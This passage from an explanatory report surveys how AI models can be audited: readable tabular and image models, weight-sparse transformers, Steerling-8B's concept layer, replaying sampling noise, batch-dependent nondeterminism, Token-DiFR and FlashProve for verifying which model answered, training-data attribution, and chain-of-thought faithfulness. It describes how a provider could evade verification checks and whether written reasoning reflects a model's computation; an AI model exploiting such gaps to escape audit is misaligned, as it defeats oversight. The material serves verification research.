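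| Model | Elo rating | Gap, all datasets | Gap, yes-or-no and category predictions | Gap, quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,368 | 17.7% | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | 1,220 | 21.2% | 22.7% | 16.9% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 34.6% | 33.1% | 38.8% |

Elo ratings measure how often one model beats another. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss. The explainable boosting machine would therefore beat LightGBM on about three datasets in ten, but would beat Kumo-Tabular on only about one in 70.

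A gap of 21 per cent means that if the additive model's error on a dataset were 0.100, the best method's would be 0.079. Some of the gap is luck, because the benchmark picks the best of 99 entries for each dataset after seeing the results, and even the leader has a gap of 4.4 per cent.

Readable models have recently fallen further behind the best models, because the best models have improved. In the original *TabArena* results, from June 2025, the gap was 15.0 per cent for the tuned explainable boosting machine and 9.0 per cent for tuned LightGBM. Rudin's expectation that a readable model can match a black box is therefore harder to defend for tables in general than it was in 2018. It may still hold for a particular table, and a court or bank can check by comparing both kinds of model on its own data. The new networks may be less obscure than their size suggests. Cheng and colleagues cite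 a study which found that several of them, despite different designs, make predictions by fairly simple comparisons with similar rows.

### Images

Yang suggests that rules do worse outside such tables because some knowledge is a matter of degree, unlike the exact rules of a formal grammar, where even a small departure is an error. No finite rule can determine whether two words are near-synonyms, or presumably whether a blurred shape is a cat. The Cyc project began trying to write down general knowledge in the 1980s, but Yang considers the task intractable by hand.

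Most readable image models therefore keep a neural network and add something a person can inspect. *Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) describes classifiers that support each prediction with an example from the training data. In one version, one branch predicts the image's category and a second then picks a training image from that category. This version correctly classified 99 per cent of handwritten digits, 83 per cent of small photographs in ten categories (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and 37 per cent of small photographs in a hundred categories. The researchers did not tune these networks for accuracy. The best ordinary networks exceed 99 per cent on CIFAR-10, though they are first trained on far more images.

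In the two-branch version, the cited image can't be the reason for the category because the network chooses the category first. In another version, the network picks a training image and takes the category from that, so the citation does determine the answer. This version was less accurate when its answer depended more closely on one specific example. It got only 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs right when it was trained to recognise each training image individually, and 65 per cent when half of its training targets were other images from the same category.

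### Language models with few connections

In an ordinary language model, each neuron connects to a great many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of these connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

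They then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a simple task, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. On average, these circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The one for quotation marks has nine connections and works as follows:

1. An early layer computes two values for each token. The first is positive for any quotation mark. The second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
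2. When the string is about to end, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value from it.
3. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit at its average activity, so the rest of the model was unnecessary for this task. Deleting only the circuit severely reduced performance.

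Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so what people learn from a sparse model may sometimes apply to the models they use.

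Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think this kind of model is unlikely ever to reach the frontier, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Even in the small models, they spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

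An automated pipeline may be able to do some of this reading. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes one that looks for an explanation of each weight separately. It succeeded for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in an ordinary model.

### A language model that routes its output through concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, has a layer of concepts just before its output, much like a concept bottleneck. Guide Labs' launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes about 33,000 labeled "known" concepts, which the model learned through supervised training, and about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which it learned without supervision. A residual carries whatever the concepts leave out. The score of each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from the three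 parts.

Guide Labs reports that over 84 per cent of the contribution comes from concepts and that removing the residual made little difference on several benchmarks. That percentage includes discovered concepts, which have no labels at the start, so somebody has to work out what they mean, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a token's score of 5.0 consists of 2.2 from known concepts, 2.0 from discovered ones and 0.8 from the residual. Concepts then supply 84 per cent of the score, but those with labels from the start supply only 44 per cent.

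In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a sceptic objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this, because changing a concept's strength must change the scores. But the model could still use reasoning shortcuts, so a concept called "clinical tone" might track something else in unfamiliar text. As evidence for the labels, Guide Labs reports that the model detects known concepts in held-out text with an AUC of 0.962. This is a good result, but it covers only text similar to the training data.

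Guide Labs also claims in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) that an auditor can find the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, and suppress them without retraining the model. Ordinary steering can do something similar, but here the steering directions are built into the model.

Any loss of performance from this design is hard to measure, because the models compared with Steerling-8B also differ from it in training data and architecture. Steerling-8B did better on average than LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two models from 2023, with less training computation. Guide Labs describes it as within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. A fairer test would train the same network on the same text without the concept layer. Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model at the level of 2023, is still far behind the best models of late 2026.

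### Programs extracted from networks

Another approach is to train a network by gradient descent and then translate the procedure it learns into code. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) does this for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state as they go. The software simplifies a trained network, looks for a small set of distinct states or whole numbers that its activations represent, and searches for a formula that gives the next state. For a network that adds binary numbers, the state might just be the carried digit.

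The software produced working Python programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 failed to solve when asked to write the code directly. Such a program is no less accurate than the network and much easier to check. But the method only works for tasks that have a short exact procedure, such as modular addition. Nobody has extracted a comparable program for writing an essay or recognising a face, and a short one may not exist.

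### Energy-based models

Energy-based models don't have to use probabilities, so people sometimes propose them as an auditable alternative to language models. Such a model assigns an energy, E(x, y), to each candidate answer y for an input x, and chooses the answer with the lowest energy. If y is continuous, a program can search for that answer by gradient descent on y, with the weights fixed.

The function E(x, y) = (y² − x)² is simple enough to follow by hand. Its energy is zero when y is a square root of x. For x = 4, starting at y = 1 with a step size of 0.05:

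| Step | y | Energy | Slope with respect to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | −12 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.07 | −9.2 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.06 | 2.0 |

The search soon settles at 2. If it starts at −1, it settles at −2, which is an equally good answer. If it starts at 0, the slope is zero, so the search stays there with an energy of 16.

In a real energy-based model, E is a neural network trained by gradient descent. Training has to raise the energy of wrong answers as well as lower the energy of right ones, or the network could give every answer an energy of zero. One common loss is max(0, 1 + E(right) − E(wrong)). If the right answer has an energy of 0.5 and the wrong one 0.8, the loss is 0.7. The loss reaches zero once the wrong answer's energy is at least 1 higher than the right answer's.

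With this design, an auditor can submit any alternative answer and compare its energy with that of the answer the system returned. If the alternative's energy is lower, the search failed. If a wrong answer has the lowest energy of all, the learned function is at fault. A language model can also score alternatives by the probability it assigns to each, so the advantage is one of degree.

The energy is computed by a trained network and comes without an explanation. Energies for different inputs aren't necessarily comparable, so an energy of 3 for one loan application and 5 for another doesn't mean that confidence is higher for the first. Designers can make the energy more informative by writing it as a sum of named penalties, such as 0 for "within budget" and 4 for "two deliveries at the same time". An auditor could then see which requirement an answer violates. This benefit comes from the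 written penalties, so a rule checker attached to a language model would provide it too.

The startup Logical Intelligence claims that Kona, an energy-based model it announced in January 2026, is easier to verify and audit than language models. A demonstration used Sudoku, where anyone can check a finished grid against the rules, whatever system filled it in. A more informative test would be to have outside auditors look for planted faults in Kona and in a language model trained for the same work, and compare how many they find in each.

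### XCON after seven years

If the label argument is right, symbolic models should become hard to read as they grow. In 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation began using XCON, a rule system that worked out which parts and cables a customer's computer needed. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years. It still performed satisfactorily, but engineers found it increasingly hard to change.

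About half of XCON's rules changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. Each rule was an if-then statement that an engineer could read, but its effect depended on the others. For example, a rule might put a disk drive in the first cabinet with enough room. If someone added a rule that placed a new kind of power supply before the drive, the drive could end up in a different cabinet even though its own rule hadn't changed. To predict the result, an engineer had to know which rules would apply and in what order. To address this, Digital rewrote XCON in a new rule language that made more of this structure explicit.

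XCON supports a moderate version of the argument. Its labels stayed meaningful, and engineers could find and edit a faulty rule, which nobody can do as directly with a neural network. But with 6,200 readable rules, people could not easily predict what the whole system would do, even though it only configured computers.

### Reasons shorter than the path

Even a small decision tree can give a poor explanation. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) show in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that the path a case takes through a tree often includes conditions that don't matter. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady job and savings, or else a guarantor and collateral. A tree might ask about these four things in that order. Here is the path of an applicant with a job, a guarantor and collateral, but no savings:

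| Question | Answer | Could the decision change if this answer were unknown? |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job? | Yes | No |
| Savings? | No | No |
| Guarantor? | Yes | Yes |
| Collateral? | Yes | Yes |

The path has four conditions, but the guarantor and the collateral alone are enough for approval. The same thing happens in the CORELS rule list from Broward County. The 22-year-old man with five prior offences had to fail two conditions before the third applied, but anyone with more than three prior offences would get the same prediction, regardless of age or sex.

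Izza and colleagues prove that for some functions the path must be longer than the reason by an arbitrarily large factor. They also prove that trees can avoid redundancy altogether only for a very restricted class of functions. They find redundant paths in trees built by different learning algorithms and in many published trees.

A program can quickly remove the unnecessary conditions by dropping one at a time and checking whether the remaining ones still rule out every leaf with the opposite decision. If they do, the condition stays out. The result is a reason with no further conditions to remove, though not always the shortest possible one. A reader who only follows the tree's branches doesn't get this shorter reason, so even a readable model may need a tool to explain it properly.

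### Do readers notice mistakes?

Experiments with people give a further reason for caution. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either how it weighted each input or only its prediction. The models behaved almost identically, so any difference between the groups came from what participants could see. About 3,800 people took part across the experiments.

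Participants who saw the weights of a two-input model were better at predicting its output, so it was easier to simulate in Lipton's sense. But they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them.

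The participants were members of the public judging apartments online. An auditor, who can spend a week on a model and deliberately test unusual cases, would probably benefit more from seeing the weights than someone making a quick estimate. But a loan officer who handles dozens of applications a day may be closer to the participants. Researchers could test whether readable models help loan officers by giving one group faulty scores alone and another group the same scores with the rules that produced them, warning some people in each group about unusual inputs, and counting the mistakes they catch.

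## Can a computation that involves chance be traced and replayed?

Whether anyone can audit a chatbot's answer depends on where the chance in the computation comes from and whether anyone kept a record of it. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on two occasions, whereas a rule list gives a loan officer the same prediction every time she enters the same applicant. People sometimes conclude from this difference that nobody can audit a chatbot, because the computation behind a disputed answer is gone.

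| Source of chance | Example | What a replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Arbitrary starting weights, shuffled training examples | The starting weights and the order of the examples |
| Noise inside the model | An image generator that starts from a random pattern | The noise |
| Choice of output | A language model that draws each token according to its probabilities | The draws |
| Rounding | Sums whose last digits depend on how busy a server is | The order of the additions |

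Developers introduce the first three deliberately, almost always with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that computes a long, random-looking sequence from one starting number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a log can store one seed instead of billions of draws. Rounding is harder to replay because it doesn't come from a generator and hardly anyone logs it.

### Recorded noise is another input

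Some models make random draws between their layers. A variational autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from that list. For each number, the network computes a mean μ and a spread σ, and the program draws a value z from the bell curve they define. A random draw has no obvious derivative with respect to μ or σ, so it seems to rule out gradient descent.

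In 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling solved this problem with the reparameterisation trick. The program draws a number ε from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and spread 1, and computes

z = μ + σ·ε

If μ is 2, σ is 0.5 and ε is 1.2, then z is 2.6. z has the same distribution as before, but its randomness now comes only from ε, which doesn't depend on the weights. A small increase in μ raises z by the same amount, and a small increase in σ raises z by 1.2 times that increase, so backpropagation works as usual.

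The same rewriting helps an investigator. Once ε is logged, the output is a fixed function of the input, the weights and ε, so methods such as activation patching work as they do on any other network. The same is true of diffusion models, which make pictures by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Anyone with the weights, the prompt, the settings and the noise can reproduce the picture, apart from rounding differences, and so has what Creel calls run transparency.

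A language model chooses from a list of tokens, so its draw has no mean to shift. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most current software for running language models uses the Gumbel-max trick instead. The program draws a separate noise value for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's score, or logit, and picks the token with the highest sum. Each noise value is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, each token's chance of being picked equals its softmax probability.

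In the earlier softmax example, three tokens had logits of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the random numbers are 0.40, 0.80 and 0.48, which give noise of about 0.1, 1.5 and 0.3. The right-hand columns show what happens if a change to the prompt raises the first logit to 2.6 and the noise stays the same.

| Token | Noise | Logit | Sum | New logit | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
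| First | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | **2.7** |
| Second | 1.5 | 1 | **2.5** | 1 | 2.5 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The model originally returned the second token, although the first was more than twice as probable. With the changed prompt and the same noise, it would have returned the first. The switch happens when the first logit exceeds 2.4.

The temperature setting multiplies the noise. At a temperature of 0.5, the original sums would become 2.05, 1.75 and 0.15, and the model would choose the first token. At a temperature of zero there is no noise, so the model always chooses the token with the highest logit. This is called greedy decoding.

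### "Would it have said the same about someone else?"

Keeping the noise fixed lets an investigator test whether a different prompt would have changed one particular answer. Suppose a chatbot advised a woman against applying for a loan, and she wants to know whether it would have given a man the same advice. If the investigator changes the prompt and lets the program draw new noise, a different answer proves little, because two independent draws from options with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 disagree about 49 per cent of the time even when the prompt is identical. If the investigator reuses the recorded noise, any difference must come from the change in the prompt or from rounding.

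The answer depends on the sampling method. Another method places the three tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with each token's length equal to its probability, and draws one random number. The first token originally covers 0 to 0.67 and the second 0.67 to 0.91. When the first logit rises to 2.6, the first token covers 0 to 0.78 and the second 0.78 to 0.94. If the random number was 0.80, the model returns the second token both times. The earlier method gives each token the same probability as this one, both before and after the change, but it implies that the model would have returned a different token.

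This problem is manageable for a deployed system, because the software uses one method and an investigator can look up which. The counterfactual then depends on that software and that noise as well as on the trained network, which supplies only the logits.

When researchers use the same mathematics for events outside a computer, such as what would have happened to a patient on another treatment, there is no sampler to look up, so they have to assume one. They can't use data on outcomes to check whether they chose correctly. Michael Oberst and David Sontag argued in 2019 that Gumbel-max is a sensible assumption because it rules out strange results. Under Gumbel-max, if raising the first token's logit changes the result, the new result is always the first token. With the line method, the same increase changes the result for a random number of 0.92 from the third token to the second, even though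 the second token's logit stays the same.

Fixed noise is less informative in long texts. Once the two versions differ by one word, the noise recorded for the fiftieth token applies to a different sentence. An investigator can still say what the model would have written, but if the two texts end in different advice, an early and unimportant change of wording may be the cause. To find out what the model tends to do, researchers instead rerun it many times with fresh noise. This takes a lot of computation, which *Forking Fast* (Geiger, 2026) tries to reduce.

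Many other investigations don't need the noise, because the transcript contains every token the model chose, and the activations at any position depend only on the weights and the text so far. An investigator can feed the whole transcript through the model in one pass and recover the activations behind every token, apart from rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues note that models often process existing text three to five times faster than they generate it. The transcript must be complete, including any hidden instructions and reasoning, and the original tool outputs.

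### Eighty versions of Richard Feynman

Identical requests often get different answers even with greedy decoding, which should make the answers identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The researchers sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

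All the texts began with the same 102 tokens, which gave the physicist's date of birth. At the next token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 again gives 1000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Such differences are usually far too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from a different text, and the two outputs diverge.

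The whole forward pass of a language model gives results that are identical down to the last bit each time it is repeated, provided that the server is handling exactly the same set of requests. Many people had assumed that the order of operations varies because a graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines tested this by repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and every bit of the results matched.

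That condition fails in normal use. To save time, a server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the software divides long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Each GPU core can handle a complete sum when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial results. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. In some mixture-of-experts models, the content of the other requests can matter too. Karvonen and colleagues explain that if each expert, a group of neurons, accepts only a limited number of tokens, other people's tokens can affect which expert handles a given token.

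Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the three operations that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. Attention was the hardest to fix. Standard software might divide 1,000 stored positions into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and use a different number of pieces when it is busy. The new version always uses pieces of 256, so 1,000 positions make three full pieces and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were the same.

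The repeatable version is slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after the team improved the attention step. The improved version still took about 60 per cent longer than the standard software, but the team had made little effort to speed up the code. The guarantee holds only while the hardware and software stay the same.

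Changing the hardware or batch size can alter a model's accuracy as well as its wording. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues used greedy decoding and varied only the number of GPUs, their type and the batch size. The accuracy of one reasoning model with seven billion parameters varied by up to 9 per cent, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models are especially exposed because they write thousands of tokens before answering, and their outputs can diverge wherever two candidate tokens are nearly tied.

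The researchers traced the variation mainly to a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. They propose storing the weights in this format to save memory, but calculating in 32 bits, which keeps about seven digits. Rounding then changes the outcome of near-ties much less often. Unlike a fixed order of addition, this method doesn't strictly guarantee identical answers, but it also helps when the hardware differs.

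A company can make its answers replayable if it accepts moderately slower responses. It has to decide this beforehand, because nobody can reconstruct the server load afterward. Outsiders could test such a system by taking a random sample of its logged answers and counting how many they can reproduce exactly.

### Checking a provider's run with a shared seed

A replay by the company that ran the model doesn't help an outsider who distrusts the company. Many firms sell access to the same open models, and a firm can save money by secretly running a compressed version. Firms can also run a model incorrectly by accident. In a comparison mentioned by Karvonen and colleagues, some firms serving the model Kimi K2 matched the reference version's use of tools only 61 to 72 per cent of the time. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It systematically kept the model from choosing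 the most likely tokens, and Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

The outsider can't simply rerun the request and demand the same text, because honest runs differ in rounding. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each token departs from what the outsider's own copy of the model would have chosen with the same noise:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed.
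2. The provider generates the answer with that seed.
3. The verifier feeds the answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which gives the logits at every position, and adds the noise that the seed produces.
4. At each position, the verifier subtracts the sum for the provider's token from the highest sum.
5. The verifier averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on various hardware.

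In the three-token example, the sums were 2.1, 2.5 and 0.3. The difference is 0 if the provider returned the second token, 0.4 if it returned the first, and 2.2 if it returned the third. Rounding typically moves the logits only slightly, so an honest provider should return a different token only when the top two sums are very close. In the experiments, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly.

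The researchers tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When they compressed the weights from 16 bits each to 4, the method distinguished the compressed model from the real one with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. Detecting compression of only the stored attention values to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because a fault this small can leave more than 95 per cent of the tokens correct, and correct tokens don't help detect it.

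Detection was hardest for the largest of the three models when the honest runs came from different kinds of hardware. In those cases, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that chose at random between the top two tokens one per cent of the time. It detected both when the verifier used the same setup as the provider, and giving more weight to rare large differences also helped. One widely used software package, run correctly, differed from the reference about as much as the compressed attention values did, so someone has to decide whether to accept a difference of that size as honest.

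The shared seed makes cheating much harder. Without it, a verifier can check only whether the tokens are about as probable, on average, as the real model's tokens should be. Karvonen and colleagues evaded that check by adjusting the compressed model's temperature until the average matched, which reduced detection to near chance. Token-DiFR still detected the compressed model. It seems important that the provider not choose the seed, because it could then try a hundred seeds, generate an honest answer with each, and return the one it likes best.

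A second version of the method compares activations. The provider sends a short random summary of its activations with the text, and the verifier computes the same summary. This detected 4-bit compression after two tokens, because activations differ even where the chosen tokens agree. But matching summaries don't prove that the model wrote the text, since a provider could write the answer by hand, run the model over it and send valid summaries.

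Both versions require the verifier to have the weights. Anyone can get an open model's weights and check a provider today by sending requests at temperature zero, which requires no seed. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, the developer would have to give the auditor a copy, and it may refuse for fear of theft.

### A proof that keeps the weights secret

Cryptography can remove the need to share the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduces FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given response. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation was done correctly, which reveals nothing about the computation's secret inputs, in this case the weights.

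1. The provider computes a commitment to its weights, which works like a fingerprint, and publishes it. If the provider later used different weights, its proofs would no longer match.
2. The provider runs the model and returns the answer.
3. Afterwards, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights turn this prompt into this answer.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

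Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the commitment takes 39 minutes and works for about 16 million requests. The customer downloads 6.5 megabytes once, then about 19 megabytes for each request of 1,024 tokens. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

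Most of the computation goes into producing the proof, which takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. A single GPU can prove about 110 tokens a second. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, adds that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, compared with about nine seconds at FlashProve's speed. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues called such proofs impractical, citing one system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a seven-billion-parameter model.

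A provider would need to prove only a sample of its answers. Proving one in a thousand, chosen at random after it had answered, would add only 7 to 10 per cent to its GPU time. If it secretly used a cheaper model for one answer in a hundred, a hundred checks would miss this 37 per cent of the time, but a thousand checks would miss it less than once in 20,000. Cryptographers have also proposed a kind of proof that takes much less computation, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and reveals only a few, along random paths from the output back to the input. A single check of this kind is weaker, so this method also relies on repeated checks.

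FlashProve is still a prototype, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) lists its main restrictions. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, requires a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, and covers only greedy decoding. Sums of whole numbers don't depend on the order of addition, so the variation that Thinking Machines found can't arise. But the proofs apply to what customers receive only if the provider serves them this version. The restriction to greedy decoding excludes most chatbot conversations, which use sampling. This restriction doesn't seem necessary in principle, since with an agreed seed the Gumbel noise is one more input to the calculation, though proving that part would take more computation.

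The checking software might also contain mistakes. Claude helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team wrote the key security guarantees as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them, because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Pogorelec points out that the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code, and that the team doesn't promise that all three agree. The two programs for checking proofs, a slow one in Lean and a fast one for daily use, agreed on every test proof.

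A mature version could settle whether the network now in use is the one that passed the last audit, as the seller of the loan model claims. The auditor would record the commitment during the audit, and the bank would attach a proof to any decision that a customer later disputes. The proof would show which model ran on which input, but not why the model refused the loan or whether the refusal was justified. A biased model's decisions could all have valid proofs.

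### Replaying the training run

Training also uses random inputs. The two-weight model ended with different weights when it started from different ones, so reproducing the final weights exactly requires the same starting weights. Replaying the training of a large network also requires the same data in the same order, the same code and the same rounding.

Rounding is harder to control during training than when the model only runs. Thinking Machines found that a language model's forward pass never needs addition whose order depends on which core finishes first, but a common method for the backward pass through attention does use it. One widely used alternative avoids such addition but requires about 40 per cent more arithmetic in that step.

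Making two programs' arithmetic match exactly can improve training. In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from answers it has sampled. One program usually generates the answers while another computes the gradients. The two programs round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In Thinking Machines' experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for this mismatch. When they made the two programs agree to the last bit, training went smoothly without the correction.

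Replaying a whole training run takes as much compute as the original, which is more than most outsiders have. A developer could instead save the weights at regular intervals and let an auditor repeat one interval chosen at random. With a thousand intervals, this would take a thousandth of the compute. The auditor could confirm that the stated data and code lead from one saved set of weights to the next, and a developer who falsified the record would risk being caught because the auditor might choose any interval.

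### Which examples made the model say that?

People investigating a model's answer often want to know which training data led to it. One can define a training example's influence as the difference between the model's output and the output it would have given if trained without that example. Measuring this directly means retraining the model without each example in turn, using the same starting weights and data order, because otherwise chance alone would change the result.

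Influence functions estimate the difference without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017. If f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, then removing the example z from n training examples changes it by approximately

(1/n) · ∇fᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example, and shows how that example was influencing the weights. ∇f is the gradient of the output, and shows which weights affect it. H is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse accounts for how strongly the other examples limit changes to the weights.

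Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is also its prediction, and trains on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with the loss ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the average, 3. To estimate the effect of removing the 6, we use ∇f = 1, H = 1 and ∇L = 3 − 6 = −3. The formula gives ⅓ × (−3) = −1, so the predicted θ is 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The estimate is far off because the 6 was a third of the data. If it had been one example in a hundred, the error in the estimated change would have been about one per cent.

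This formula is harder to apply to deep networks. With a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. H may also have no inverse. In the two-weight model, for example, the loss is the same everywhere on the curve w1·w2 = 1.5, so it doesn't determine where on the curve the weights should be. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, but training of large networks usually stops before that.

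Researchers can check an attribution method by removing random groups of training examples, retraining and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones. For deep networks, the predictions of earlier methods often correlated only weakly with the real changes. MAGIC, a 2025 method by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, gives every training example an adjustable weight, treats the entire training run as one differentiable function and backpropagates through every step. This yields the exact derivative of the final output with respect to each example's weight, without H. When they removed a small share of the data, the correlation between predicted and real changes was above 0.9.

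MAGIC requires a replayable training run because the backward pass has to revisit every step exactly as it happened. Checkpointing keeps memory use manageable, but the calculation still takes more computation than training did, and each output to be explained requires a separate calculation. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on small image classifiers and on the fine-tuning of modestly sized language models, but nobody has applied it to the full training of a leading model.

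The Allen Institute for AI offers a tool called OLMoTrace for its OLMo models, whose training data are public. The tool finds long passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds. When the institute had people rate the top documents for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, the average was a little under 2.

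A document can match a model's answer without having caused it. The model might have produced a common phrase without having seen that document, and a document that did shape the answer may share no wording with it. In a dispute over whether a model has copied someone's article, a word-for-word match may be most of the evidence needed. Investigators who want to know why a model gives bad medical advice can use matches to suggest which documents to suspect, but they would then have to retrain the model without those documents, or use a method such as MAGIC, to find out whether the documents were responsible.

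## Is a model's written reasoning a record of its computation?

An investigator who wants to know why a model gave bad medical advice can start with the model's written reasoning, which is easier to examine than its training data. Most current chatbots write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, can run to thousands of words and looks like a readable record of how the model reached its answer. Whether it is one depends on how much of the work the model does in the text and how much it does in internal computation that it doesn't write out.

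### Numbers on the page

A language model with 60 layers can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps before it produces a token. Later positions can draw on activations from earlier ones, but information only moves up through the layers, so layer 10 can't use a result that first appears in layer 50. Only the chosen token goes back in at the bottom, as input for the next pass. Writing therefore lets a model do longer calculations than a single pass allows.

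Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86 and writes "47 × 80 = 3760, 47 × 6 = 282, so the total is 4042". By the time it writes the total, 3760 and 282 are part of its input. A researcher can test whether it uses them by changing 3760 to 3670 and letting the model continue. If it now writes 3952, it added the written numbers, and if it still writes 4042, it got the total some other way. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews similar tests on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. According to the review, faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure.

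Even when the model uses the text, the text doesn't show how each token was computed. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the forward pass that produced it took billions of multiplications. Some of that computation can itself be reasoning, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting.

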